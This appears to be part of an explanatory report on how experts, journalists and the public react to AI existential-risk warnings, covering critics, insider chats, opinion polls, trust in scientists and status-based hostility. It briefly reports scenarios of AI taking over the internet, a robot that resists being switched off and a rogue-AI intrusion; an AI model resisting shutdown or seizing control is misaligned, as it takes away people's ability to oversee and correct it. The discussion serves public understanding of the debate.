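Technology journalists made some of the same complaints as the BBC's interviewees. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, described Coxon's thread as another doomsday post that left the public anxious and with no idea what to do. She objected to the lack of a remedy, while the former OpenAI employee wanted to know the mechanism and the evidence.

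Coxon had partial answers to both. In his BBC interview, he struggled most when asked what an AI apocalypse would look like, according to the Turkish account *Eski Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon BBC'ye konuştu*. He said an AI takeover of the internet, the scenario in Dario Amodei's essay, could realistically happen within six months to a year. He had also mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons, but Mesazhi noted that he hadn't explained how they would do it.

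Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) summarized an online question-and-answer session in which he gave more detail about what to do. He suggested putting useful applications, such as medical discoveries, ahead of raw intelligence, and he urged people to demand more transparency from AI companies. He also thought that going slower could reduce the risk to zero, a claim that needs at least as much support as the warning.

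It is fair to complain that Coxon's thread was old news, and he seems to have agreed. Gizmodo, which called him a "doomlord", was astonished by how big a reaction this "not-at-all breaking news" got, and noted that Coxon had acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets about what AI's leaders believe. But an old warning can still be correct, and its age counts against it only if the people who gave it also predicted when something would happen and got it wrong.

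Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. This is a good reason to distrust confident short deadlines, including Coxon's, but a weaker reason to doubt that the danger exists. Newport's response was hostile as well as skeptical, as its title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suggests. Hubinger had said that he feared his industry's technology could kill everyone, and the title recasts this fear as a threat from his employer.

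"Science fiction" is another common description, though not always a contemptuous one. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* applies it to the percentages that lab employees give for the risk, arguing that a number makes guesswork look like mathematics. The same article accepts that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe AI could harm humanity, and says it would be unwise to dismiss their fears completely. But if the risk can't be quantified, a confident estimate of almost zero is also guesswork.

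### AI as ordinary technology

Other critics see AI as one more powerful technology that people will adapt to. In early 2026 Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that he finally felt the existential threat of AI and asked what would be left for humans to do. *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*, in The New Indian Express, reported one user's reply that every big technological change, from the printing press to the internet, had felt existential at first. That was a reasonable reply to Pham's worry about people losing their purpose. It doesn't address the danger of a system that resists being switched off, which earlier technologies like the printing press didn't pose.

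*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

Andrew Ng gave one of the best-known statements of the ordinary-technology view. Ng co-founded Google Brain, once Google's main AI research team, and has taught machine learning to many programmers through his online courses. In June 2023, a week after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did see risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but he thought AI's benefits in areas such as medicine and education far outweighed them.

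Ng cited four other people who had pushed back. Among them, Emily Bender and Matteo Wong, who writes for The Atlantic, saw talk of extinction as a distraction from more pressing problems. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, and Ng added examples from a website that collects them, including a fear that elevators would cause brain fever. Such a list shows that people are bad at judging new technology, but it leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right, so it can't show that AI is harmless.

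The fourth was Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, who said that a large, quiet majority of the AI community was busy building useful software and didn't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Manning was probably right that most researchers weren't preoccupied with extinction. But many of the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed a few months later gave a sizable probability to extinction or something about as bad, so any quiet majority was more worried than he suggested.

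Ng's letter was skeptical but not hostile. He said he respected several of the people who had signed the statement, felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and planned to talk to people who could explain the danger to him. By that October he was more suspicious of motives, and told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

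### A skeptic who took the call

In 2024, two AI safety advocates, Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, offered to talk with people who had used ChatGPT and heard some of the arguments but didn't see how AI could seize control from humanity. A technologist who publishes online as levon003 accepted. levon003's *AI Safety* describes a friendly conversation in which Ladish and Tyre presented specific arguments and tried to find out which premises levon003 found implausible.

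The writer's main objection was to the idea of superintelligence, doubting that any AI system would do much better than existing groups of people, such as companies. A large number of AIs would have to coordinate, and they might have the same trouble doing so as humans, although shared memories and faster communication could help. Self-improvement also requires a reliable signal of what counts as an improvement. An AI could learn a great deal by talking to people on video calls, but only at the speed of conversation. These are reasons to expect slower progress.

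The case for existential risk doesn't depend on AI being conscious, since a system can pursue a goal and resist interference without any inner experience. The writer also struggled with the case because it seemed to depend on a consciousness unlike a human one, which they found almost impossible to imagine.

The writer also felt that evidence could settle very few of the questions, and so gave a lot of weight to what experts seemed to agree on. Many engineers are probably in the same position. They know how software behaves but have never studied this argument, so the disputed surveys of AI researchers matter more to them than they would to a specialist.

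The writer came away skeptical but interested, then read an introduction to the subject by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which seemed useful and even-handed. *The Compendium*, which Connor Leahy co-wrote, seemed too vague and one-sided to be worth much more than a glance.

### "Jacob took the group chat public"

The New York Times described a very different mood inside the companies that September. The article, as republished in The Straits Times, quotes messages from an internal Anthropic chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had said what everyone there had been saying all along. Another wrote approvingly, "Jacob took the group chat public".

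A dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told the newspaper that colleagues were talking in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organize and raise awareness of the risks. After the Hugging Face intrusion, nine people described discussions at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in which many agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, aimed to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments. Some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they'd signed.

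According to Slashdot, CNN spoke to a staff member who lay awake over how AI could hurt humanity, and to a researcher who had recently left an AI company and thought most people in that community would say there was "some chance of it killing everyone". Coxon told the BBC that some AI workers were so afraid of the instability ahead that they were thinking of buying land. He also said that people in the industry were "genuinely frightened", according to *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026).

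*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter on slowing automated AI research, is the best evidence that the concern extends beyond a few friends. About 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. They signed before Coxon's resignation made the subject famous, so his thread can't have caused their concern.

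Still, the letter doesn't measure opinion among AI staff. Google and Meta alone employ far more than 1,400 people, most of whom don't build advanced AI, so it isn't clear what share of the relevant staff signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never heard of it. The request was also modest enough that someone could support it because of cyberattacks or mass unemployment and still think extinction very unlikely.

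### Why the accounts differ

The BBC and the New York Times described different people. The BBC's article was about doubters, some of whom had already left the companies they talked about. The Times relied on employees who knew about private efforts to organize, and such employees are more likely to sympathize with those efforts. Neither group was a random sample, and nobody has published an anonymous survey of staff at a leading AI company that could show which group was more typical.

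They may also disagree less than they appear to. A researcher who puts the risk at 2 percent agrees there is "some chance" of AI killing everyone, but might laugh at Coxon, who told the BBC there was "a strong chance" of everyone dying in the near future unless development slowed down.

Opinion also seems to vary between companies. TechSpot reported that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had. If he is right, hiring may partly explain this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to choose a company that talks about the danger. The type of work matters as well. Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Drake Thomas of Anthropic all work on safety, as does Julie Steele of OpenAI, who called for a slowdown. But the concern extends beyond safety teams. Coxon worked on making models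 more capable, and Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon's thread that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

Staff at the leading companies also work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out. This early access could explain why they are more worried than engineers elsewhere. It explains less well why insiders disagree with each other, because the former employees who laughed once had similar access, though perhaps to weaker models.

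Current staff can't always speak freely, which makes their public statements hard to interpret. Marks stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who also said publicly that he feared AI would kill everyone, alluded to getting into more trouble, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already published an open letter demanding "a right to warn" the public. Barrabi's *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (2024) reported that the letter also argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

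These limits probably hide some of the worry, but they could hide skepticism too. To voice skepticism publicly, an Anthropic employee who thinks the fears are silly would have to contradict the chief executive and several senior colleagues. Voicing alarm doesn't always harm a career, either. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, to the board of its nonprofit in the same week that he said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

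Some employees had a practical reason to speak up that September. They told CNN they expected to lose influence as AI got better at improving itself, because a company has less need to listen to researchers it can replace with models.

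## What does the general public think of the warnings and the people who give them?

In polls from the autumn of 2026, most Americans said that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Pollsters asked much less about the people who give the warnings. Fear of AI is a poor guide to trust in them, because a voter may think AI is dangerous and still suspect that a chief executive who agrees has a commercial motive for saying so.

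### How many people fear the risk

In 2026, four pollsters asked Americans about AI and the survival of humanity. Public First, a London research firm, polled for Politico within a week of Coxon's resignation, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30. David Shor of Blue Rose Research, which polls for Democrats, posted figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his AI newsletter. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports an earlier poll by the magazine The Argument, completed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

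| Poll | Respondents | What they chose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Blue Rose Research, autumn | US voters | Very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
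| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15 | 2,064 US adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Fewer people agree with stronger statements. Quinnipiac's question was hedged with both "could" and "potentially", and it measured concern, not likelihood, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. When The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, only about a quarter agreed, though some of the gap between the polls may be due to the events of the summer.

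Politico summarized its poll result as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That total includes the 26 percent who saw a moderate risk, the 20 percent who saw a significant one and the 17 percent who were almost certain. The Polish news site Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that another 15 percent saw a very low risk and 7 percent saw none. Strictly speaking, a very low risk also means that AI could destroy humanity, so Politico could have put the figure at 78 percent. Counting only the two strongest answers would have given 37 percent.

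Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Across all six countries, an average of 12 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were somewhat more likely than the others to hold this view.

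Public fear that AI will end humanity predates Coxon's thread. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. By March 2025, the combined share had fallen from 46 to 37 percent. But most of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled for Yahoo in October 2025 thought AI would destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025).

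So in 2025 more people expected AI to destroy humanity than were concerned about it. Opinion may have shifted between March and October, but the words "one day" probably matter too, because people can expect a disaster without worrying about it if it seems far off.

In the same October poll, 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since both answers had a majority, at least one person in ten gave both. These people reject the first premise of the usual argument for existential risk. They may have pictured a fairly stupid system in charge of weapons, or not compared their answers.

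Many people also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Existential-risk researchers study misuse as well, but their argument centers on loss of control, which fewer Americans chose as the greater worry.

### Slower, but not stopped

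Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on September 20. Fifty-five percent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest, nearly a third, were unsure or didn't answer, though 69 percent of all respondents had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

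Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing because AI was already advanced enough and continuing because more powerful models would bring large benefits. It found that 48 percent chose the pause, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slowdown instead.

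CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though "harm" covers far more than extinction. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans held that view in an October AP-NORC Center poll.

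### Why so few people make it a priority

In Shor's figures from that autumn, AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly tied with crime. That was after its importance had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

The Argument's poll shows that, before the summer, there was only a weak link between expecting AI to cause human extinction and treating it as a priority. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but 25 percent thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2 percent or so make up about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, almost the same as the 6 percent of all voters who ranked AI that highly.

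Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. Respondents had only two choices, so a person worried about rent and medical bills had none left for AI. AI researchers' answers show a similar gap between what they think is possible and what worries them most. Some voters may also feel that they can't do anything about the risk, and some probably hadn't thought about it until a pollster called. Agreeing in a survey that AI might end humanity commits a person to nothing. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk very seriously, doubted that the shift in opinion that autumn would look as large after adjusting for how little most voters think about AI.

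### Whom do people trust?

No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they trust the people who warn of extinction, or whether they think the warnings are sincere or hype. Interia noted that some commentators didn't believe Coxon when he wrote that his thread wasn't marketing, but nobody has measured how much of the public agrees with them.

The survey question closest to this one asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The polling firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69 percent named either international bodies or AI researchers at universities or nonprofits. Far fewer named AI companies or their leaders.

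This is only mildly encouraging for academics like Hinton and Bengio and nonprofits like METR. The question was about AI researchers, many of whom think extinction very unlikely, and respondents may not have had any particular nonprofit in mind. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and respondents had considered a list of AI's possible benefits and dangers, including extinction, before answering.

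Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30 percent trusted nobody. Adults who opposed developing advanced AI under current conditions were the group most likely to trust no one, so the people most inclined to agree with the warnings may be among the hardest for any expert to reach.

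Company leaders have the biggest problem with public trust. Quinnipiac found that 24 percent of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45 percent had none at all. Amodei and Altman are among the best-known people to have warned about AI, so this distrust could lead the public to dismiss their warnings as publicity. It could also make the warnings more frightening to people who believe in the danger and doubt that these men will handle it well. The poll doesn't show which effect the distrust has.

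The opinion research firm Engagious tested this more directly, though on a small scale. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals rated messages about AI as they listened. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced this appeal with an account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which most participants had never heard of. The new script was much more persuasive and horrified many participants.

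Engagious concluded that a real example made catastrophe plausible where famous names had not. That may well be right, but the August script had other changes too, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The groups were also used to test messages in support of regulation, so they don't show how people would react to a warning they came across on their own.

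Trust in institutions is just as unsettled. In spring 2025, RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers read this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents distrusted every option.

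### AI scientists and other scientists

The best academic evidence on trust covers AI scientists as a whole. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel of American adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each group on 13 statements, using a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages, with higher scores more favorable:

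| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists came last overall, and familiarity hadn't made their views more popular, since the ratings barely moved between February 2024 and February 2025. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to a perceived lack of prudence, because AI scientists got their lowest score on unintended consequences. But scientists in general also did badly on that item, and AI scientists trailed them by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). The public seems to think AI scientists are competent but reckless, and not especially trustworthy.

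These ratings don't measure what people think of existential-risk researchers. A respondent who considers AI scientists reckless may agree with Coxon, who said much the same about his former employers, or may group him with the people he criticized, since he helped build their models.

### Why people rejected the warning in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, studied public reactions to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In its first survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 31 percent who disagreed.

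Among people who objected to the statement, the most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. Many were reacting to its comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought climate change would cause a catastrophe first. Younger people raised this objection more often than older people (43 percent versus 28 percent).

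Another 23 percent said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 percent said it wasn't a threat yet. One respondent couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. About 9 percent thought people would always control AI, often because they believed it could do only what somebody programmed it to do. That belief is partly mistaken, because developers train modern AI rather than program it line by line.

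Hardly any of this was hostile. Only 3 percent called the idea science fiction, including one who thought "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". Rethink Priorities' list of themes has no category for suspicion of the signatories' motives, although several signatories ran AI companies. Critics in the industry were already claiming that the warnings served commercial interests, but this doesn't seem to have been a common reason for ordinary people to reject them. That may have changed since 2023, as the companies have become much better known and less popular.

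### The public, the industry and the politicians

People in technology aren't clearly less afraid than everyone else. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent of Americans, and 43 percent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Those who had worked in the industry were also more likely to be unconcerned, at 51 percent compared with 45 percent, because fewer of them were undecided.

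AI experts and the public differ more in what they hope for. *Most Americans don't trust AI* reports that in Pew's 2024 survey, about three quarters of AI experts expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with a quarter of the public. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52 percent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than any other group listed. But these workers' favorite option was slow, heavily regulated development, so some of them must have supported both. Neither result about these workers deserves much weight, because a sample of 2,000 adults can't have included many of them.

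Some industry leaders blame the people who warn about AI for its unpopularity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that "doomers" had spread a negative narrative, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. The warnings may have contributed, but most of the public's complaints are about other things. In YouGov's technology survey, 84 percent were concerned about misinformation and 83 percent about privacy, twice as many as feared the end of the human race. Futurism lists problems that people could learn about without the warnings, such as pollution from data centers, lost jobs, scams and users' mental breakdowns.

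The public was less politically divided than its leaders, though that has begun to change. Walter and colleagues found that ideology explained 2 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists in 2023. "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. In an October 2025 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI wasn't a polarized issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

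More recent figures show a gap opening between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals since 2023, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Democrats had gone from being more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest to being less confident. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident; by August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

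President Trump, who has called the fears a hoax, favors fast development. His voters are less sure. In the Politico poll, 61 percent of them saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 72 percent of voters on the left. Trump's voters also preferred a pause to continued development, by 44 percent to 40. But nearly half of them thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks, so Trump is closer to his voters than their answers about a pause suggest.

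Voters on the left supported a pause by 58 percent to 28. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and has proposed banning superintelligence. He complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Not all of Trump's allies agree with him. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, appeared alongside Sanders at a Washington forum on AI in September. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, Republican Josh Hawley showed a slide about the Hugging Face intrusion. An observer of the hearing, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought that senators of both parties took the danger of losing control seriously, though not necessarily the danger of extinction.

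## How much of the hostility is about status?

Ordinary Americans who rejected the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 rarely insulted its signatories. Contempt is easier to find among people who build AI, study it or write about it for a living. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of insults that critics had used, including "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who considers the danger grave, suspects that many critics have their own standing to protect.

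That suspicion covers several motives. Engineers may resent outsiders who claim authority over their work, or they may feel accused of doing wrong. They may also be competing with existential-risk researchers for students, jobs and attention. Each motive should produce different behavior. An engineer who objects to unqualified outsiders should calm down when a qualified person gives the same warning, but one who feels accused has no such reason to calm down. A rival should grow more hostile as the field gains prestige.

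### Who gets to speak about AI

In 1983, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to separate real science from whatever they consider outside it. Drawing that line can extend their authority, push out rivals or protect their independence. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) applies the idea to AI and describes two possible futures, in which machine learning researchers either expel research on the technology's social effects from their field or expand the field to include it.

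Existential-risk researchers were easy to treat as outsiders at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky was self-taught and worked outside universities, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher. Yampolskiy reports a common complaint that leading safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk. He replies that people don't have to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. That is a good answer about the general danger, but it is less convincing for specific claims about how training goes wrong, where practical experience should count for something.

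Some researchers also seem to have been protecting their independence. According to Yampolskiy, after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers told its authors they worried about the paper's effect on AI's development and funding.

Academics have described the suspicion themselves. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the feeling to suspecting that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that some established researchers place users of LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, on the peak of "mount stupid", meaning that they know little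 but are very confident.

The forum post *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, whose author thinks humanity is unlikely to survive, blames the culture of computer science. The author complains that in this culture "a good idea is worthless without formalism, proof, or data". Many scientists would accept a milder version of this standard as part of their job.

Academics may have a reason for distrust that has little to do with rank. Safety researchers often publish on forums rather than in journals or at conferences. When Krueger asked why, they typically said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test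 of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was small, one person judged the papers and there was no comparison group, so the result can't show that alignment research is less well checked than the rest of AI. But it is still fair for skeptics to ask who has checked the work.

People who warn about AI draw boundaries too. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts by defining AI safety research as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably agree, but they often treat research on some of those harms as marginal or not really safety research. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. According to Transformer, people first have to earn "significant trust" from existing members.

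Yampolskiy also limits who counts as an expert. He argues that most AI experts are the "wrong experts", because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. He compares them to cement specialists, who wouldn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. The comparison has some force, but it also applies to people on his own side. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who give warnings about existential risk much of their authority, spent most of their careers making neural networks work.

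### A warning that sounds like an accusation

When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Anyone who still worked there could take this as criticism of their own ethics.

Psychologists have studied how people react to that kind of implied criticism, though not in arguments about AI. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked American students who ate meat what they thought of vegetarians. The title refers to belittling people who act from moral motives. The researchers suspected that meat-eaters do this to vegetarians because they expect vegetarians to look down on them.

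In the first study, 47 meat-eating students rated the morality of vegetarians and meat-eaters on a scale from -3 to +3, then guessed how vegetarians would rate the same two groups. The students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral, by 0.32 points, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points, about nine times as large. They also wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent included at least one negative word. Most of the negative words described character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of -0.52).

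That correlation can't show which came first, since people who already disliked vegetarians may have assumed that vegetarians were smug. So in the second study, Minson and Monin randomly varied the order of the questions for 255 meat-eaters. Some answered four short questions about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The others rated vegetarians first. Answering the four questions first made the ratings slightly worse, by about a third of a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant a worse opinion, the first group averaged 3.79 and the second 3.62.

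Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment that is closer to Coxon's case, because it involved someone who refused to take part. Students had to pick a burglar from a lineup in which the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. One student refused to choose and called the task offensive. People who had only read about the task preferred this student to one who had gone along with it, but people who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked the student who refused.

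These studies are evidence about AI development only by analogy. They suggest that a person who quits on principle will irritate those who stay more than those who were never involved. They also suggest that the wording of a warning matters. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who spoke of moral duty than from one who spoke of consequences, and thought less of the vegan who spoke of duty. If this carries over to AI, "you are acting irresponsibly" should cause more resentment than "I think there is a 10 percent risk", even when the same person says both.

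Some engineers do seem to hear warnings about AI risk as an insult. Yampolskiy quotes Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, responding to the story of a coffee-fetching robot that won't let anyone switch it off. LeCun said that building it would take "extremely talented engineers" who were also "extremely stupid and careless". This is an argument about how engineers work and deserves an answer as one, but it also shows that someone who builds these systems can take the warning as an accusation of stupidity and carelessness.

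The reaction inside Anthropic doesn't fit the theory well. Colleagues who had stayed at the company should have been among the most resentful, yet several publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger said Coxon was correct. Hubinger works on alignment, so he may not have felt accused, and many of his colleagues were already worried about AI when they joined. But some of the harshest mockery came from journalists at Gizmodo and Zeteo, who had no reason to feel guilty because they don't build AI models.

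Minson and Monin also found, unexpectedly, that the students who had first imagined being judged defended meat-eating slightly less, even though they thought worse of vegetarians. Their average was 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.15 for the other students. The difference was only marginally significant until the researchers took the students' opinions of vegetarians into account. If the difference is real, people can belittle a critic while the criticism is having some effect on them, so mockery is poor evidence that a warning has failed.

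### Competition for students, jobs and attention

AI safety was easy to ignore when it was a small field with no prestige, but it has grown quickly, and this has given other researchers a reason to resent it.

The main sociological study of the field, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. It then examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues think the four activities reinforce one another, and that the community has a lasting influence on how everyone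 else thinks about AI because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes an AI safety community in which many members had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They posted work online without peer review because the subject felt so urgent, and they quickly built on each other's posts. The community also created its own charities, think tanks and polling organizations. Ahmed objects to some of the results. She says that technology companies moved people who could have worked on other things onto language models, and that institutions must have been fragile if they "so quickly fell for this hype".

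Her description of the network is useful whatever one thinks of the hype. But the study covers one community and deliberately doesn't examine parallel ones in depth, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, many of which also have forums, prizes and career advice. It appeared in the journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. So Ahmed and colleagues are also taking part in a dispute over who should shape the discussion of AI. Ahmed, who also specializes in AI ethics, is on the same side as many AI ethics researchers, who feel that existential risk draws attention from their own subject.

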